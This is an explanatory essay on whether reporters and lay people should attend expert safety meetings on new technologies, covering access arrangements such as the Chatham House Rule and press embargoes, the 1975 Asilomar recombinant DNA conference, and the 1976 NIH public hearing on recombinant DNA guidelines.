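# Should the public and journalists attend expert meetings on the safety of new technology? The arguments and the precedents

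## What it means to open or close an expert meeting

An expert safety meeting is a gathering, usually by invitation, where specialists discuss a technology's risks and often issue recommendations. The best-known example is the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Later meetings have covered influenza viruses, the human genome and artificial intelligence.

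Most of these meetings have no legal power, but who attends them matters because the officials who write the rules often know less about the technology than the attendees do, and may turn the meeting's statement into policy. The standing committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have a similar influence. The agency may disregard a committee's opinion, and occasionally does. But according to *11 New Consumer Advocates to Join Advisory Committees in 2013*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the committees' opinions often foreshadow the FDA's decisions.

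People who want wider attendance argue that those who will live with a technology should be able to see, and perhaps shape, the decisions about it. Defenders of closed meetings reply that specialists talk more frankly without an audience, and that some of what they know could help someone do harm. The two sides are often arguing about different things, because "open" can refer to reporters, to the public, or to the vote.

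### Watching, speaking and deciding

An observer may watch and listen but has no part in the decision. A participant may speak and, if the meeting holds a vote or issues a statement, may help decide the outcome. Some participants can speak but not decide, so it helps to treat these as separate powers.

In *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, the policy scholar Archon Fung (2006) asked three questions about public forums: who takes part, how they communicate and reach decisions, and how much authority their conclusions carry. Anyone may attend a typical public hearing, but the vast majority of attendees never offer a view, and officials usually promise the few who speak only that they will consider what they heard. At a New England town meeting, by contrast, the residents' decision becomes policy.

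An FDA advisory committee combines all of these roles in one process. The FDA says a committee ordinarily has nine standing members with relevant expertise, and most also have a consumer representative and an industry representative. The industry representative speaks for the regulated companies but has no vote, according to the FDA's *Advisory Committee Membership Types*. Whether a consumer representative can vote depends on the seat, according to a recruitment notice from the FDA (2024). Members of the public can comment but do not vote. Nonvoting members can still raise points that change the discussion.

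American courts have recognized that watching has a value of its own. In *Richmond Newspapers, Inc. v. Virginia* (1980), a newspaper company challenged a judge's decision to close a murder trial to spectators and reporters. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that people assemble in public places not only to speak or act but also "to listen, observe, and learn". The U.S. Supreme Court found a right to attend criminal trials, which had been open for centuries, but it did not create a right to attend scientific conferences.

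### The degrees of access

Organisers have a good many options between a locked door and a public vote. Roughly from most closed to most open, they are:

1. A secret meeting. Outsiders do not know that it is happening, and nobody tells them later.
2. A meeting announced only afterwards. The organisers may publish a statement, but by then nobody outside can influence the discussion.
3. A meeting under the Chatham House Rule. People who were there may repeat what they heard, but may not reveal who said it or who else was present.
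4. Reporters under embargo. Journalists sit in the room and agree to publish nothing before a set time.
5. Reporters free to publish. Stories can appear while the meeting is still going on, early enough for outsiders to react.
6. A live broadcast. Anyone with a connection can follow the sessions without relying on a reporter's choice of what to quote.
7. Lay observers. Members of the public attend in person and listen.
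8. Lay participants. Members of the public question the experts and put their own views.
9. Lay people with a vote. They help to decide what the meeting recommends.

The options are listed in this order for convenience, and organisers can combine them. Embargoes, broadcasts and the Chatham House Rule control what information gets out, and lay seats and lay votes control who takes part. For example, a meeting could give ordinary citizens a vote and still forbid everyone to name the speakers.

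A place further down the list is not always better, either. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein published a "ladder" of citizen participation, with eight rungs from manipulation up to full citizen control. Fung objected that the ladder combined a measure of how much influence people have with the judgment that they should have more. He argued that in some settings, giving advice is the more suitable role for the public.

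### The Chatham House Rule

The Rule dates from 1927 and takes its name from Chatham House, an international affairs institute in London. Participants may use the information they receive, but they may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation" of a speaker or anyone else present. The Rule can cover a whole meeting or one session. Chatham House's *Code of conduct* recommends it for occasions when people might otherwise hold back because of a perceived allegiance, for instance to an employer or a political party. The institute uses the Rule at only a small proportion of its own meetings. Most are on the record, which means anyone may quote a speaker by name.

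Under the Chatham House Rule, an audience member may post about the discussion online as long as the post identifies nobody. The Institute of Directors' *What does the Chatham House Rule actually mean* makes this point and describes the belief that the Rule guarantees total secrecy as a common misconception. The Rule's wording does not exclude reporters, and a journalist who accepts it can report the arguments without the names. Organisers who want more protection can use Chatham House's stricter category, "off the record", under which nobody may publish the information at all.

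The organisers of at least one AI meeting misread the Rule in this way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) says that the organisers admitted no media and applied "Chatham House Rules", which it explains as a ban on sharing anyone's talks or statements without permission. That is much stricter than the real Rule on what was said, but the organisers were looser about names. The same account includes the speakers' names, a link to a list of participants and a captioned group photograph, all of which the real Rule would forbid without some agreed exception. It is therefore worth checking what an organiser means by the Rule.

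Some scientific meetings go further still. The Gordon Research Conferences are a long-running series of research meetings, and their *Policies* treat everything a person presents there, including remarks in discussion, as a private communication that nobody may quote without the speaker's written approval. The policies also ban recordings and photographs of slides, keep guests out of the lectures, and require applicants to hold a degree in science or engineering or an acceptable equivalent. An outsider can know that a conference is taking place and still have no legitimate way to learn what anyone said there.

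### Embargoes and the choice of reporters

Under an embargo, a news organisation gets advance access in return for holding back its report until a set date or time, as the Council of Science Editors' *Responsibilities to the Media* describes. Science reporters took up the practice in the 1920s, and according to Scientific American's *How the FDA Manipulates the Media*, the journalists asked for it and had to persuade the scientists. If everyone publishes at once, nobody has to rush for fear of a rival. Medical journal editors still give this reason, and *Journals and the Media*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), refers to a "level playing field" for reporters.

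The agreement has no legal force. Physics World's *Mind the hack* reports that people in the trade often call it a "gentleman's agreement". The threat of exclusion from the next briefing makes people keep to it.

An ordinary embargo delays the story but leaves the reporter free to check it. A "close-hold" embargo also forbids the reporter to seek outside comment before the story runs. The FDA imposed one in April 2014, when it briefed selected reporters on new rules for electronic cigarettes, and it warned that anyone who broke the terms would lose access to future briefings. The same year, a Harvard-Smithsonian astronomy centre told a dozen reporters in advance about a claim that researchers had detected gravitational waves from the early universe. The reporters could consult only scientists who had already seen the papers, and the centre's list of these scientists included theorists but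 no experimentalists. The signal actually came from cosmic dust, an error that Scientific American judged only an experimentalist was likely to spot.

So when a meeting admits the press under embargo, the terms of the embargo also matter. If it lasts until the meeting closes, readers learn of the argument only when the statement is finished. If the embargo is close-hold, they may also get the organisers' account with no independent check.

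Organisers also choose which reporters to admit. The Science Media Centre, a British charity, arranges press conferences at which scientists brief journalists. Under its *Policy on which journalists can attend SMC press conferences* (2026), only journalists can attend, and the events are aimed mainly at specialist reporters, who sign an embargo agreement when they join the centre's lists. One stated reason for favouring specialists is that editors have at times assigned political or general reporters to stories such as the MMR vaccine and genetically modified crops, and the coverage suffered. A general reporter can still be admitted, case by case, when a specialist is unavailable.

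Conferences can also set conditions for the press. The *Annual Meeting Press Policy* of ARVO, an association of eye researchers, requires reporters to get a presenter's approval before reporting data from a talk or poster. It also bars representatives of special interest groups from registering as press.

### Who counts as "the public"

People who complain that a meeting shut out "the public" may mean any of at least three groups, and admitting one does little for the others.

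Unaffiliated citizens represent no organisation and have no special stake in the technology. Fung noted that when anyone can attend a meeting, wealthier and better-educated people tend to come in greater numbers, as do those with strong views or special interests. He considered random selection the best way to ensure that a group resembles the population. This is the idea behind many citizens' panels, in which small groups of lay people hear evidence, question experts and write conclusions.

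Civil society groups are organisations outside government and business, such as unions, charities and campaign groups. They usually send paid staff who know the subject and how to argue about it. This makes the staff effective participants, but also rather unlike the average citizen. The groups can claim to speak for their members, and sometimes for a cause, but not for the public as a whole.

People who work in the laboratory, live near it or would take the drug are directly exposed to the risk, but they may not belong to any group. The National Academies' *Engaging Communities, Stakeholders, and Publics* (2016) discusses such people at length because its subject is gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population as the organisms breed. The committee used the word "communities" for people who live near enough to a trial or release site to have an immediate interest in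 it. It rejected a narrower definition based on shared, identified risks. Under that definition, the residents of an island where scientists released an engineered mouse might not count if nobody had identified a risk to them, so whoever defined the risk would in effect decide whom to invite.

Even the wider definition has unclear boundaries. The National Academies asked whether organisers should also invite people from the neighbouring island, tourists, or the taxpayers who funded the research, and gave no general answer. One person can belong to several groups at once. The "public" at any meeting is also only part of the population, and the method of recruitment helps determine which part.

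A meeting can also have a public seat with no ordinary member of the public in it. The FDA's consumer representatives may nominate themselves or be nominated by a consumer organisation. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests* reported that public interest groups told the agency many of these seats were empty or went to people with ties to universities, industry or patient groups. Those are the critics' own descriptions, from a session on reforming the committees.

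Burger's 1980 opinion treated the press as "surrogates" for the public. That is reasonable when it comes to watching a meeting, because few people can spend three days at a conference and a reporter can tell the rest what happened. But reporters do not speak for the public at the meeting. Nobody has elected or appointed them to argue the neighbours' case, and most editors would object if they tried.

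Experts from other fields are not lay people, though organisers sometimes cite them as proof of breadth. The 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico brought AI developers together with specialists in economics, law and ethics. A lawyer may know little about machine learning, and a public health doctor may ask questions that no virologist would think of, but both attend for their professional knowledge. A lay person attends for some other reason, such as living nearby or having been chosen by lot.

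### An invented meeting of 100 people

Suppose 100 people meet for three days to recommend safety rules for research on an engineered virus. In one version, the organisers admit 15 reporters under an embargo that ends with the meeting. Four staff members of campaign groups and one neighbour of the laboratory may speak but not vote. In the other, the organisers apply the Chatham House Rule and give the reporters' 15 seats to citizens drawn by lot, who may speak and vote.

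| | With reporters | With citizens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virus specialists | 68 | 68 |
| Experts in law, ethics and public health | 12 | 12 |
| Reporters | 15 | 0 |
| Campaign group staff | 4 | 4 |
| Neighbours of the laboratory | 1 | 1 |
| Citizens drawn by lot | 0 | 15 |
| People who may speak | 85 | 100 |
| People who may vote | 80 | 95 |
| What outsiders can learn | What was said and by whom, after the meeting | What was said, without names |

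If reporters attend, newspaper readers can find out which virologist argued for the weaker rule, but only experts vote. If citizens take the reporters' places, lay people cast 15 of the 95 votes, but outsiders can't find out how any particular scientist argued. The neighbour, who would be among the first to catch an escaped virus, has no vote in either case.

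## Asilomar, 1975: reporters inside, the public outside

The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA ran from 24 to 27 February 1975 in Pacific Grove, California. About 150 people attended, nearly all of them molecular biologists. They had to decide whether to end a pause in some of their own experiments, and what precautions to take if they did. Sixteen reporters sat in on the sessions and agreed to publish nothing until the conference ended. No lay citizens took part, and the scientists who most wanted the public involved sent a letter instead of attending.

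Fifty years later, people still hold the meeting up as a model and still attack it. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls it "near-mythic" and says its legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* calls it a poor model for governing gene editing. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, gives the fullest account of who attended and on what terms, drawing on the conference tapes, several archives and interviews with attendees. He was hardly neutral, since he directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981 and established the research rules that grew out of the meeting.

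### How the question left the laboratory

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial genes. He planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan that June at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. By one account, Pollack also told his students that nobody should do the first, messiest experiments in secret and then present everyone else with the result at a press conference. Berg consulted other scientists and put off that part of the work.

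The wider alarm came out of a private meeting, a Gordon Research Conference attended by about 140 molecular biologists in New Hampshire in June 1973. Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, described an enzyme that made it much easier to splice DNA from different sources. According to John Lear's 1978 history, *Recombinant DNA: The Untold Story*, Boyer had promised his collaborator Stanley Cohen not to talk about their current work.

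Two listeners asked the conference chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to find time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, the scientists still there voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences asking for a committee on the subject, and then voted to publish the letter. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Singer's recollection that the vote to write was overwhelming and that the vote to publish passed by a smaller but still substantial majority. Outsiders learned of the problem because the members of a private meeting chose to tell them, though some would have preferred not to.

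The Academy gave the job to Berg. In April 1974 he and six colleagues he had chosen met for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and in July they announced their conclusions at a press conference. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in a cell. They also called for an international meeting early in 1975.

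By Lear's account, Cohen asked to join this small committee, but Berg turned him down, saying its members would be cancer researchers. Cohen feared that the committee's conclusions would affect his own field most and threatened to publish a rival letter. He eventually became one of the eleven signatories of the committee's letter.

### Two conferences at the same site

Berg had already held a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses at Asilomar in January 1973. Three colleagues proposed names, and he chose the final list of about 100 scientists, all but one or two of them American. The organisers made no effort to invite the press. According to Peterson's *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010), recombinant DNA came up only incidentally.

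The organisers did publish the proceedings, which contain at least one newsworthy exchange. Francis Black of Yale argued that if five or ten people lost their lives in the effort to control cancer, that loss might be small compared with the number of lives the effort could save. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that he could not accept the deaths so easily, because the victims might have no connection with the research.

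The organisers reversed both choices for the second conference. They let reporters in, and they decided not to publish proceedings because of the time and labour required, though they kept audiotapes for an archive.

| | January 1973 | February 1975 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main subject | Tumour viruses | Recombinant DNA |
| Scientists | About 100, almost all American | About 150, from 13 countries |
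| Reporters | None invited | 16 |
| Published proceedings | Yes | No, but tapes in an archive |
| Who settled the guest list | Paul Berg | Paul Berg |

As a result, much of what later readers know about the 1975 debates comes from journalists. Fredrickson had the tapes, but for some of the sharpest clashes he relied on *Biohazard*, a 1977 book by Michael Rogers, who covered the meeting for *Rolling Stone*.

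### Berg's guest list

The organising committee met in September 1974 and first discussed which foreigners to include. Berg asked for suggestions but decided the final list of invitations himself. According to Fredrickson, it came to about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries, all from "molecular biology's elite". They came as individuals, not as delegates of any organisation, although Cobb notes in *Money and murder* (2025) that some worked for companies and government agencies. The list of participants includes people from Merck and General Electric.

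David Baltimore of MIT told the opening session that participants had been invited for their expertise or their involvement in the science. That rule kept out some specialists as well as lay people. Philippe Kourilsky, one of the French participants, later regretted the absence of ecologists "with a global point of view". Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, thought far too few participants knew how to handle dangerous germs. He asked the members of one working group to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that could cause an epidemic, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. In an interview a few months later, he called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad".

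Anderson's objection is different from the complaint about the public's absence. The meeting was about whether altered bacteria might escape and make people ill, but most of the scientists there had trained in other fields. More epidemiologists could have filled that gap, but members of the public could not have.

Berg did admit at least two people who wrote in on their own initiative, though both already knew enough to write to the right person. Richard Roblin, a microbiologist with an interest in bioethics, wrote to the Academy in 1974 to ask what had become of the Gordon conference letter, and he ended up on the organising committee. Roger Dworkin, a law professor at Indiana University, wrote to ask whether he could speak at the conference, and Berg let him.

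*Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (Dworkin, 1978) is the most searching critique by anyone who attended. Dworkin counted six organisers, 82 American and 52 foreign scientists, 16 reporters, and four people whom the press called lawyers. He was one of the four and, like two of the others, a law professor. One of those two also kept a role in a law firm. The fourth, Daniel Singer, was a practising lawyer, but he was also vice president of a bioethics institute and the husband of Maxine Singer, one of the organisers.

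### What the reporters agreed to

The number of reporters at Asilomar was almost certainly 16. Fredrickson lists 16 by name and employer, and Dworkin and Cobb give the same number. Time's *DOOMSDAY* says 18 attended but names none of them. Eight of the 16 wrote for daily newspapers, including the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine*. Six worked for scientific or medical publications such as *Nature*, *Science* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. The other two came from the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation and *Rolling Stone*.

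All 16 reporters agreed to file no stories until the conference ended. Fredrickson leaves it to Lear's book to explain how the organisers arranged this. He mentions no ban on seeking outside comment, which suggests that this was an ordinary embargo rather than a close-hold one.

The participants set one more condition for reporters during the meeting itself. The organisers were taping the sessions for their archive, and any speaker could ask them to stop the tape. Then the scientists noticed many microphones that belonged to the press. After some discussion, they let reporters use their recorders to prepare stories but prohibited them from broadcasting any part of the tapes.

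Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge molecular biologist and another of the organisers, recalled a vote on whether reporters had to switch off their recorders when a speaker went off the record and the official tape stopped. In *The influence of the press at the Asilomar conference 1975*, an interview recorded in 1994, he said that he and perhaps one other European voted yes and everybody else voted no. At the press conference afterwards, a *Washington Post* reporter asked how he dared to come to a country with a free press and suggest such a thing. Brenner answered that he was dead against the press being there at all, because he believed in "the inalienable right of adult scientists to make fools of themselves in private".

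He attributed the lopsided vote to Watergate. President Nixon had resigned six months earlier, after a scandal the *Post* had helped expose, and in a second interview, the DNA Learning Center's *The media at Asilomar, Sydney Brenner*, he says everybody was worried about a cover-up. Few Europeans understood how strong the feeling was. If he is right, the scientists may have voted to allow the microphones more from fear of what people would think if they refused than from a belief in openness. He was recalling a show of hands in old age, though, and his two accounts differ slightly on whether anyone else voted as he did.

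No speaker asked for the tape to stop, and the participants were not noticeably polite in front of the reporters. Anderson went through one working group's report criticising its grammar, Maxine Singer publicly asked Watson what had changed since he signed the call for a moratorium, and on the last morning a man shouted that the meeting had "prostituted" his group's careful statement. This doesn't prove that everyone spoke freely, since there would be no record of remarks that people held back. Grace reports a claim by the author Henry Bourne, based on what Cohen and Boyer told him, that the atmosphere was so unpleasant that scientists were afraid to speak or vote as they really thought. But Bourne's complaint was about pressure from the organisers and other scientists, not the press.

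The embargo left the public no time to object to the interim rules before they took effect. Reporters could not publish until the conference ended on Thursday, and the organisers held a press conference on Friday. That same Friday, a new NIH advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories in the United States. The permanent guidelines took until June 1976, so outsiders had 16 months to argue about those.

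### The letter from Science for the People

On Wednesday morning someone handed out copies of an open letter from Science for the People, a radical group of scientists that had grown up during the Vietnam War. The letter said that decisions about this research must not go ahead "without public participation". The group did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own, and wanted the moratorium to continue until several proposals for widening public input had taken effect. The conference never formally discussed the letter, and the morning continued with scientific talks.

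The letter's nine signers were bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists at Harvard, MIT and Boston University. Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard was the best known, because his team had been the first to isolate a gene, in 1969. So one group of biologists was demanding that another let the public in, and neither group could show that the public had asked it to speak.

Peterson's account of scientific politics in those years gives context for the letter. Radical scientists and moderate reformers agreed that the implications of genetic research should be discussed in forums open to everyone. But the radicals also wanted the public to have much more say in which research went ahead and how, while the reformers thought scientists should take the lead because they had the knowledge to weigh the risks. Berg had partly met the demand for open discussion by admitting reporters, but he had done nothing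 to give the public more say in decisions.

It is unclear whether Berg shut the group out. Krimsky and Lear, who wrote separate histories of the controversy, differ on details but agree that Berg invited Beckwith, who did not go. Jonathan King, the MIT biologist who became the group's most quoted member, did not attend either, and the record does not show whether Berg invited him.

### One evening of law, and a rushed final vote

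The organisers limited discussion of policy to two slots, on Monday afternoon and Wednesday night. In the first, Harold Green, a Washington lawyer and law professor, praised the moratorium and predicted that the government would eventually decide public policy. Dworkin recalled that when people in the audience asked about policy between the two slots, the chair ignored them or ruled them out of order.

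On Wednesday night three speakers had 20 minutes each. Daniel Singer reminded the scientists that the public was paying for the research and would have to have a say. Alexander Capron, of the University of Pennsylvania, criticised them for failing to face the policy questions they had come to answer. Dworkin then explained that they and their institutions might have to pay damages if the research injured anybody, and that workplace safety regulators might also take an interest. This would have been elementary to lawyers, but he wrote that the scientists reacted to the idea of liability much as a lay person reacts to the idea of virulent bugs crawling out of a laboratory.

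The organisers stayed up most of the night to finish their statement. Several of the drafters told Dworkin the next day that the legal session had greatly influenced their thinking and the text. He had an obvious interest in believing them, but other accounts agree. Time calls the talks a "calculated shock treatment" that worked, and Fredrickson says that the scientists came away determined to close ranks and show the world that they could finish what they had begun. The episode illustrates the difference between watching a meeting and taking part in it. The three lawyers probably changed the statement by speaking for an hour, while nobody credits any of its wording to the sixteen reporters who listened for three and a half days.

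The participants received the 2,500-word statement (an approximate length) at 8.30 on Thursday morning and had to leave by noon. Berg wanted to find a consensus informally. Somebody asked whether they would vote on each paragraph, and Brenner then forced a vote by proposing a single sentence, to the effect that the pause was over and work should go on with proper safeguards. Participants raised their hands, and Berg recorded overwhelming agreement.

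The rest went less smoothly, with people proposing amendments from the floor so fast that Dworkin found it hard or impossible to write them down. Anyone who asked for a repetition or a fuller discussion was reminded of the time and assured that the wording did not have to be perfect because this was not a "legal" document. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording. One observer counted about four hands against. Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against, and two more scientists, including Kourilsky, later said they had too.

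Some participants voted in favour without much conviction. Anderson said in 1990 that he had voted yes because he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative. The organisers edited the text again after the vote, and Grace reports that some participants were unhappy with how much it differed from what they had approved. From the start, the organisers had regarded the statement as their own report to the Academy and had hoped to avoid a vote.

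### Did the reporters make people trust the result?

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, wrote that the conference had gained the public's trust, and that this trust was "undeniably increased" because more than 10 percent of the participants came from the news media and were free to criticise everything once it was over. The percentage is about right, since 16 reporters among 150 or 160 people is between 10 and 11 percent. "Undeniably" is harder to defend, because Berg was judging his own conference almost 30 years later and cited no poll or other measurement of public opinion before or after it. He also gave most of the credit to the fact that the scientists doing the research had raised the alarm themselves.

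In an interview with Grace he made the point more modestly, saying that the presence of the media kept the event from looking like "a secretive meeting of scientists" whose conclusions everybody else had to live with. This limited claim seems right, since it would have been difficult to accuse the organisers of hiding the discussion with reporters from the *New York Times* and *Rolling Stone* in the room. Brenner remembered a fear of a cover-up, which suggests that such an accusation was a real possibility.

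The evidence on how the coverage affected public opinion is contradictory. Fredrickson describes the first reports by journalists who attended as "generally laudatory, respectful". Time says that the scientists went home believing they had calmed public fear but had increased it, because newspapers that had paid little attention until then "erupted with scare headlines". Neither account includes a count of the articles or a quotation from one. Both could be true if the specialist reporters who attended wrote the respectful reports and other writers, or headline writers at the same papers, produced the scare headlines. That would fit the Science Media Centre's reasons for preferring specialist reporters, but nobody seems to have checked it against the newspapers of 1975.

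Even the respectful coverage included criticism. The *Washington Post* reported on 9 March that Lederberg believed the organisers had "railroaded" the meeting. Without reporters, such a complaint might have stayed inside the profession for years.

The 16 reporters may not have been fully independent of the scientists they covered. The communication scholar Rae Goodell argued in *How to Kill a Controversy* (1986) that science reporters depended on prominent scientists for access and explanations, and tended to adopt their view of what the story was. Reporters at the conference had strong reasons to do the same, because they spent three and a half days on a highly technical programme. Fredrickson jokes that they earned honorary degrees in molecular biology.

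Victor McElheny, who covered the meeting for the *New York Times*, says in the DNA Learning Center's *Why Asilomar conference was a bad idea, Victor McElheny* that he became a science reporter partly out of an "idealistic devotion" to science. Despite the title, he objects to the moratorium letter of July 1974, not to the conference. He thought the letter would bring on a storm of ill-informed political and public interference and dash realistic hopes for the research. He later became the founding director of a centre at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Readers who relied on the *Times* in 1975 were therefore relying on a reporter who feared public interference more than he feared the experiments. His outlook cannot represent that of all 16 reporters, and Rogers's book shows that *Rolling Stone* had sent someone quick to notice a quarrel.

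McElheny was nevertheless critical of the conference. The DNA Learning Center's *Attempting the impossible at Asilomar, Victor McElheny* records his view that the participants tried to settle technical, political and social questions in a single week, which no group of people is equipped to do. In the Center's *Asilomar as a poor model for the interaction of science and society*, he adds that city councils, state legislatures and congressional committees all took up the issue over the next two or three years, so the scientists' experiment in regulating themselves "wasn't keeping the wolf from the door".

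Berg knew about those disputes but still considered the conference a success, because attempts to ban the research or overturn the recommendations never gathered enough support. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) also note that the United States avoided restrictive national legislation, and they credit the effort to inform the public. The organisers largely agree with McElheny about what happened, but they judge the meeting by how the fight ended rather than by whether it prevented one.

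Winning the fight would support Berg's claim about trust only if trust was the reason for the win, and there were other reasons. McElheny wrote in Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) that the main bill in Congress died partly because two House committee chairmen disliked each other. Berg himself told Grace that people lost interest in a ban once they saw the commercial prospects. Having reporters there may have helped, but this evidence doesn't show how much.

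### The "expert town meeting" and its critics

Senator Edward Kennedy, who held a hearing on the new genetics about two months after the conference, complained that the scientists had been making public policy and had been doing so in private. The meeting was not literally private, since 16 reporters attended. But Kennedy was objecting to scientists making the decision, and the reporters' presence did not change that.

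Dworkin developed the same objection at length. He compared the conference to a town meeting in colonial New England, where the leading men proposed and the townspeople ratified. The participants at Asilomar ate together at fixed hours, shared rooms with assigned roommates, and had little reason to leave the site. They already had similar outlooks, and they had to agree on something by Thursday noon. Dworkin counted press attention among the pressures to agree. If he was right, admitting reporters may have made the scientists more anxious to present a united front, a drawback that Berg does not mention.

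He also wrote that scientists outnumbered policy experts by about 35 to one. His figures were 140 scientists, including the organisers, and four lawyers. The imbalance showed in what the meeting discussed. Nobody raised the possibility of not doing the research at all, and Dworkin thought it would have been pointless to try, because the technique already existed and had generated too much excitement. Berg and Singer reply that they deliberately left ethical and legal questions off the agenda, partly for lack of time and partly because applications such as the genetic engineering of humans were still speculative. That is a reasonable defence of a three-day programme, but it also confirms that the organisers decided both who attended and what was discussed.

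Dworkin's most quoted charge is that the conference had only "the appearance of consensus" because the dissenters had stayed away. He speculated, as he admitted, that delegates from Science for the People would probably have lost the vote or had to accept a compromise, and that either way their presence would have lent the statement moral authority. By staying away, he suggested, they kept the right to criticise it. This makes sense as strategy, but his word "boycotted" goes beyond the record, which documents one invitation to one member of the group.

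He may also have overestimated how much the absentees would have changed. The meeting's open opponents, Watson and Lederberg, wanted fewer rules. A few signatories of the letter would have argued for more, but they would hardly have altered the result of a show of hands among 150 people whom Berg had chosen for their involvement in the research.

His stronger argument holds regardless of who stayed away. When scientists decide what controls will apply to scientists, he argued, anyone can accuse them of being foxes guarding the chicken coop. The accusation may be false, but they have no way to refute it, and a decision on a subject this controversial cannot survive that. Admitting reporters does not solve the problem, because even if they show that the scientists behaved well at the meeting, scientists still made the decision.

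Dworkin gave the organisers credit for halting their own work, inviting their opponents and the press, and risking the anger of their colleagues. He thought it unfair to blame six scientists for failing to involve the "general public" when nobody in history had worked out how to do it. He wanted new institutions with real legal power that could take up a problem before the technology arrived. He thought no meeting of experts could do that, whoever else attended, and he did not ask for lay people at the next one.

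Sheldon Krimsky, who published a history of the controversy, *Genetic Alchemy*, in 1982, was more willing to redesign the meeting. According to Fredrickson's summary, Krimsky criticised the choice of participants, the unclear decision-making, the limits on discussion, the lack of public participation and the handling of dissent. Krimsky suggested that the organisers could have asked health organisations to nominate specialists in infectious disease, immunology and medical microbiology. They could also have put out an open call for papers, and approached environmental groups for expertise and occupational health groups for participants.

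These proposals would have met Anderson's complaint about missing specialists, and the occupational health groups might have spoken for the technicians, who would be the first exposed to infection, but the proposals would not have brought in any unaffiliated citizens. Krimsky also conceded that opening up the process risked losing control of the issues. The organisers had a Thursday noon deadline and a moratorium to resolve, and they barely got a statement approved by participants whom Berg had picked himself. With a wider guest list they might have failed to get one, which would have been acceptable to the nine biologists who had asked for the moratorium to continue.

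## Public hearings and a citizens' board on recombinant DNA, 1976 to 1978

Lay people had no part in setting the interim rules at Asilomar, but in February 1976 they testified at a federal hearing on the permanent guidelines. That summer the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, appointed a board made up mostly of lay residents to judge the research. By the end of 1978, non-scientists had guaranteed seats on the NIH's recombinant DNA committee.

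In an essay quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, Paul Berg recalled a fear among some scientists that public debate would bring "debilitating restrictions or even prohibitions". According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg joined a protest in 1978 against lay members on the NIH committee, arguing that they would not understand the science.

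### The NIH hearing of February 1976

The NIH's advisory committee on recombinant DNA, then composed entirely of scientists, finished its draft guidelines in California in December 1975. Its chairman, DeWitt Stetten, telephoned Donald Fredrickson, the new NIH director, and came back downcast. He told the others, "He wants to have a public hearing on them." Fredrickson tells this story at second hand in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* and says that many people resented his decision. No law required him to consult anyone before issuing guidelines to the scientists he funded. He thought an open discussion was the only way to reduce the tension and prepare a defence of whatever he decided.

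Fredrickson held the hearing in Bethesda, Maryland, on 9 and 10 February. He convened his general advisory committee, whose members knew about social science, education and communications as well as medicine, and added former members and consultants on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. The NIH announced the meeting in the government's official gazette, members of the public testified, and reporters covered it. Fredrickson asked the committee whether the draft balanced scientists' responsibility to the public with their freedom to pursue new knowledge. He best remembered the advice of a judge, David Bazelon, who told the NIH to "let it all hang out, warts and all", because rules that the public did not accept would be worthless.

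Fredrickson's written decision appears in the National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). It sets out what people asked for at the hearing and in letters afterwards, and how he responded.

| Request | Fredrickson's response in June 1976 |
| --- | --- |
| Obtain laboratory staff's informed consent | Required the lead scientist to explain the risks to staff, but no consent form |
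| Monitor workers for illness | Required written reports of certain accidents, and began looking into long-term monitoring |
| Require certain kinds of member on each institution's safety committee | Recommended a mix of disciplines and access to knowledge of community attitudes |
| Make those committees' decisions public | Recommended that they keep minutes open to inspection |
| Turn the guidelines into federal regulations | Postponed the question |
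| Prepare an environmental impact statement | Ordered one, but issued the guidelines first |
| Ban work with SV40, the monkey virus in Berg's original plan | Allowed it under strict containment |

The decision seldom identifies which requests came from scientists, but it does report that scientists generally wanted no federal regulations, while some of the public commentators wanted them. Fredrickson later wrote that the changes after the hearing mainly added administrative structure, and that some of the "shoulds" in the text became "shalls".

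One of the biggest technical changes to the draft, a ban on deliberately releasing altered organisms into the environment, started with Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist on the drafting committee. The draft allowed researchers to release the organisms once tests had left no reasonable doubt of safety. Curtiss wanted more specific tests and a review before any release, and Fredrickson went further and prohibited deliberate release altogether.

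According to Fredrickson, most of the public comment urged caution but favoured going ahead, so there is little evidence from the hearing that outsiders wanted to stop the work. He had an interest in reading the comments that way, but the NIH published the full transcript and the letters, so anyone could check.

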